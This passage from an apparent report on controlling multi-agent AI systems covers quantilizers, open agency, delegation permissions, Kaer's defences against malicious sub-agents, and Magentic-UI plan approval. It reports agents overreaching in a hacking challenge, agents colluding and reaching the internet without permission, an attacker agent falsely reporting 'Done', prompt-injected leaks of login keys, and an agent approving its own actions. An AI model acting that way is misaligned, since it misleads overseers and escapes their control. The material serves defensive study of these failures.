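With twenty choices, the orchestrator can reject only the worst 11% of options each time, so it does little better than an ordinary administrator. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this problem, but the orchestrator then can't add or revise sub-plans as results come in. It could instead choose once among complete policies that include how to respond to surprises, if it had a collection of such policies.

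Hard tasks cause a similar problem. If only one ordinary plan in a million succeeds, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance. Expected harm could then be up to a million times its usual level. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) also object that a quantilizer doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects, since it will still pick harmful actions some of the time.

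How well a quantilizer limits harm depends on where its ordinary plans come from. Human administrators rarely start a sub-agent with control of forty machines, so a quantilizer that imitates them would rarely do so either, and the limit covers harm done by sub-agents as well as by the agent itself. If the plans come from a language model, the ordinary level of harm may already be high. In AISI's hacking challenge, Mythos 5 overreached in 21% of its runs. A quantilizer that drew its plans from those runs would have no useful limit with q = 0.1, and with q = 0.5 it could still overreach up to 42% of the time.

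## Limits on what an agent is permitted to do

Permissions limit what an agent can do whatever its objective is, whereas a penalty changes what it has reason to do and a quantilizer changes how it picks a plan. If the payroll server rejects the orchestrator's login, the orchestrator can't use that login to wipe payroll's archive, even if its objective is badly designed or it makes a mistake in pursuing a good one.

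### Separating plans from the power to carry them out

Eric Drexler proposes an "open agency" in place of a single agent that plans internally and then acts. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps. Each agent gets a bounded task with a schedule and a budget, and independent monitoring guides changes to the plan.

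In the server move, three models might each write a plan while other models check the plans for steps that could lose data or cause long outages. A copying agent would get access to two servers only after the IT manager picked a plan. The models that write plans would have no access to any server, so a bad plan would have no effect until somebody accepted it.

Drexler does not object to using single agents for driving or board games, which need quick decisions. His model is meant for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

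An open agency has an advantage over a single agent when one system plans and another acts. The plan then has to exist in a form that the second system can follow, and people can usually read it too. The designer can also withhold access from the planner, and other systems get a chance to catch its errors. Deadlines and budgets are not an advantage of the open agency because, as critics rightly point out, a designer can give a single agent the same ones.

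How many errors a group of critics catches depends on how different the critics are from one another. Suppose a critic misses one harmful plan in ten. Two critics that err independently will both miss one in 100, but two that share the same blind spot will still miss one in ten. Drexler says a single model could in principle fill every role, but copies of one model may well share blind spots. The copies might also cooperate against the people in charge, as the Hugging Face agents did.

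Choosing among finished plans also gives people less influence than it seems to. Picking one of eight proposals supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of guidance, and even picking one of four billion would supply only 32. A detailed plan may contain many thousands of bits. They can steer the plan more by asking for revisions, because every round of comments adds information.

### Passing authority down the chain

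A sub-agent's authority should be no wider than its parent's. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, calls this rule scope attenuation and applies it to every step of a delegation.

Current login systems make the rule hard to enforce. Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a person give one service access to their data on another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) notes that this access can continue after the person goes offline, which suits an orchestrator working overnight. The paper proposes adding credentials for AI agents to the protocol. *AI Identity* warns that without such changes, organisations end up letting an agent pose as the user or giving it a broad, permanent key. When one agent delegates to a second, which then delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every server trace the authority back to a person.

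Researchers have worked out parts of a solution. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic tokens that an agent can pass on but cannot add permissions to. A language model may still choose what the original token covers, so the cryptography doesn't guarantee that the permissions suit the task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) ties each grant to one agent, one permission and one period. The grant expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it sooner. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a term in a contract and adds rules for chains of delegation on top of an organisation's existing access rules.

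For the server move, the grants might look like this once the orchestrator has added the name conversion:

| Sub-plan | Permission | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Read the old server, write to the new one | Only the 200,000 customer records | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Test the copy | Read both servers | 500 steps | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |
| Convert the names | Write to a separate file on the new server | Only the 4,000 garbled names | Wednesday, noon |
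| Switch over | Change the address that other programs use | One change, with at most an hour offline | Friday, 2 a.m. |
| Delete the old copy | None until the IT manager approves | One folder on the old server | One hour after approval |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter limits for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

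Revoking a permission can also stop work that outlives a sub-agent, such as a deletion still scheduled on the old server. This works as long as the server checks permissions when a job runs and not only when an agent schedules it.

A sub-agent may serve several projects at once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that revokes individual links in the chain of delegation and keeps a shared agent available as long as another valid link to it remains. If the sub-agent that tests records also works for payroll, cancelling the server move needn't interrupt the payroll work.

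The narrowing rule needs an addition for resources that agents use up. Suppose the orchestrator may use 40% of the network and gives each of five sub-agents the same allowance. None of them has a wider grant than the orchestrator, but together they could try to use 200%. The orchestrator has to divide its allowance among them, for example 8% each.

### When the plan changes

Permissions that fit Monday's plan stop fitting as soon as the orchestrator revises it. When the orchestrator added the name conversion, no sub-agent had permission to write converted names. When it moved the switch-over from Thursday noon to Thursday night, a permission valid only at noon became useless but would still have allowed an outage during the working day. When it dropped the deletion, any delete permission it had already granted became unnecessary and dangerous.

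The company could grant in advance everything that any later plan might need, but the limits would then exclude very little. It could instead let the orchestrator write new permissions after every report, much as AOrchestra's orchestrator chooses the tools for each new sub-agent. But a malicious sub-agent could then gain access by writing a report that leads the orchestrator to grant it.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) designed *Kaer* to avoid both problems. They point out that existing defences mostly allow or block an action without adapting the plan. In Kaer, the user first approves a list of capabilities for the whole task. A language model, the planner, then divides the task into subtasks and assigns each one an agent and some of these capabilities. An ordinary program checks that every capability is on the user's list and that each agent's results go only to agents that may receive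 them. While a subtask runs, a gateway blocks any tool that the subtask's capabilities don't cover. After the subtask ends, it blocks everything the agent tries.

An agent that fails must report why to the planner by choosing from twelve fixed conditions, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted", rather than writing its own explanation. Any combination of these conditions carries at most 12 bits, while a page of text carries thousands, so a malicious agent has little room to pass instructions to the planner.

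The planner can then repair the unfinished part of the plan in seven ways:

- run a subtask again
- rewrite its instruction
- change its capabilities
- give it to another agent
- add a subtask
- remove a subtask
- change which earlier results a subtask receives

The program checks the repaired plan against the same rules. If the planner requests a capability that isn't on the user's list, the user has to approve it for that particular subtask and agent. The task ends after a fixed number of failures.

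Kaer's threat model assumes that the agents may be attackers but that the orchestrator, the planner, the tools and the language models can be trusted. It doesn't cover an agent that misuses a capability it has been granted, for example by deleting files it is allowed to edit. The check on each plan doesn't depend on the planner's motives, though, so even a planner that wanted more power would need the user's approval to go beyond the list.

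### What Kaer blocked and what it cost

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark of 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appears only during the work. In one task, which resembles the server move, the agents have to move customer records to a different kind of database and find that the field names are inconsistent. The researchers also wrote 14 goals for an attacker, such as deleting data or sending files to an outside address. For each system and model, they did 820 runs in which the agent that reads files was malicious and another 70 in which every agent was honest.

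They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence of this kind, and with ControlValve, which sets, before the work starts, which agents may act and in what order. Each cell below gives the share of honest runs that completed the task, then the share of attacks that failed.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91%, 35% | 79%, 48% | 84%, 50% |
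| ControlValve | 54%, 70% | 34%, 80% | 54%, 79% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74%, 76% | 60%, 76% | 51%, 72% |
| Kaer | 64%, 92% | 66%, 88% | 41%, 80% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, 533 of the 820 attacks succeeded against Magentic-One and 63 against Kaer. Kaer's fixed failure reports account for a good deal of the difference, since 199 attacks succeeded when its agents could explain failures in their own words.

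The protection made Kaer less useful. Kaer completed 45 of the 70 honest runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Magentic-One completed 64. Kaer's planner often needed a fact that the fixed conditions couldn't express, such as the location of a missing file. In the server move, the sub-agent testing the copy could report that its input contradicted the evidence, but not that accented names were garbled because the two servers store text differently. The planner might then order a second copy, which would have the same fault.

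Kaer's advantage over ControlValve is less certain than its advantage over Magentic-One. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer completed seven more honest runs than ControlValve, but the 70 runs repeat only 14 tasks. With DeepSeek, Kaer completed fewer runs than ControlValve and blocked almost the same share of attacks.

One of the most effective attacks on Kaer was to do no work and report "Done". This succeeded in 34% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kaer doesn't check the results of subtasks that agents report as successful. It never succeeded against Magentic-One with that model, since Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply.

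Mallick and colleagues then had a language model check each result, but still passed only the fixed conditions to the planner. Against an attacker that always reported success, this check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 97% with both GPT models. With DeepSeek, it also raised the number of completed honest runs from 29 to 38.

An attacker who knows how Kaer works could also use a malicious agent that repeatedly claims an input is missing. The planner might then send that agent other agents' results without asking the user. The limit on repairs and the rules about who may receive which results restrict this attack but don't rule it out.

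### Approving a range of actions

Kaer checks every new plan against a list. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes approving a range of actions, called a delegation envelope. The agent acts by itself inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it or does nothing. An action is inside the envelope only if it fits the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and has the right person's authority.

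One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may reserve a fare and draft a message if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the extra fare is below a set limit. It asks first if the extra fare is close to the limit, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip. It must also use airline data less than 15 minutes old.

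An envelope can still apply after a plan changes because it doesn't specify a plan. If the IT manager allows a switch-over on any night that week, with at most an hour offline, the orchestrator can move it from Wednesday to Thursday without new permission. Support staff who had announced Wednesday would still be disrupted by the change, unless the envelope also ruled out late changes.

An agent often can't be certain whether an action is inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb therefore require more confidence for more serious actions, though they don't say how much. The deletion example from an earlier section suggests a rule. If an action brings a gain of g whether it is right or wrong, and does h of harm when it is wrong, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is at least

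1 − g/h.

In that example, g was 1 (the disk space becomes free either way) and h was 50, so the threshold is 98%. The threshold drops to 80% for a change that has the same gain but that the company can undo at a loss of 5 units. An orchestrator that is 95% sure could make the reversible change but would have to ask before deleting anything. An overconfident orchestrator would ask too rarely, so somebody has to check its estimates against what actually happens.

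The wording of a permission can also change which actions it allows. Armesto and Kolb propose testing this by rephrasing the terms without changing their meaning. Suppose one version permits ten actions, and a paraphrase permits eight of these and two others. The versions disagree on four of twelve actions, so the envelope's stability is 1 − 4/12, or 67%. A company should probably rewrite a permission if paraphrasing it changes the permitted actions that much.

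Nobody has tested delegation envelopes yet. Armesto and Kolb present them as a framework with hypotheses for later experiments. Both are executives at a company that develops related software.

### Approving every plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which the user approves the plan itself. It adapts Magentic-One so that the orchestrator shows the plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before pressing "Accept". To replan during the work, the orchestrator needs the user's approval again.

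Magentic-UI also guards individual actions. Developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, scrolls a page without asking, and has a language model decide whether a click needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks, including fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None worked with the normal settings, which is encouraging. But if each attack had a 10% chance of working, all 24 would still fail about 8% of the time. The normal settings also isolated the agents from the user's computer and gave them a browser without saved passwords, so we can't tell how much approval contributed.

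With the protections switched off, hidden instructions caused the system to reveal private login keys. In another case, the system logged into its own interface and approved its own actions. An approval step is therefore useful only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

In a separate test, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of tasks from GAIA when it worked alone and 51.9% when a language model with notes on how to solve each task played the user. This gain isn't the effect of plan approval, because the simulated user also helped during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

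Twelve people also used the system for an hour each. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences, and one called this planning step the best part of the interface from a safety perspective. Others found some requests for approval unnecessary:

- Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.
- Three found it excessive to approve a new plan just after they had asked for the change.
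- Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

One participant noticed that the system was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. If people routinely approve what they haven't checked, approval uses up their time without protecting them.

The number of requests can also become a problem. On a set of difficult browser games, Magentic-UI replanned in about half the tasks. Suppose each agent replans three times an hour and the manager needs two minutes to read each new plan. One agent then takes up six minutes of the manager's hour, and ten agents fill it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* relates this limit to the span of control, the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively. If a delegation envelope covered nine of every ten replans, the same manager could handle up to 100 agents but would see far less of what each one did.

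Even a manager who reads every plan won't see every change. In Magentic-UI, an agent can take several actions within one approved step and change its approach without returning to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more than the step described.

### Permitted steps with harmful results

A series of permitted actions can still do harm. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company lets an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. Similarly, the orchestrator might have one sub-agent with permission to read customer records and another with permission to email suppliers. If the first passes its results to the second, the second could email customers' details to suppliers without either sub-agent exceeding its permissions.

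*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Someone has to identify those combinations in advance, but twenty permissions form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes, which is too many to review. Restricting where sensitive information can go, as Kaer does, is more practical because one rule covers many combinations.

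Harm can also occur when one agent misunderstands what another means. A sub-agent that knows it should free space on the disk, but not that invoicing needs the records, could delete them without exceeding its permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that such misunderstandings spread when agents carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. It recommends that an agent question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even when the request is allowed.

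Requiring permission also doesn't help when the person granting it lacks relevant information. If the orchestrator had asked on Thursday morning to delete the old copy, the IT manager might have approved, because nobody had yet mentioned the invoicing program. Permissions also don't restrain an agent that finds a way around them, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident when they reached the internet without permission, so whatever enforces a limit has to be out of the agent's reach.

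Tighter rules usually make a system less useful. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ControlValve's rules for instructions raised the share of blocked attacks from 42% to 70% but lowered the share of completed tasks from 76% to 54%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely and how harmful an attack is.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer completed about 27 fewer tasks in every 100 than Magentic-One and stopped about 57 more attacks in every 100. A rough calculation, ignoring the value of tasks completed during attacks, shows when Kaer is the better choice. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 completed tasks do good, Kaer is better when a malicious agent takes part in more than about one task in 200. If a successful attack does only as much harm as one completed task does good, Kaer is better only when about a third or more of all tasks involve a malicious agent.
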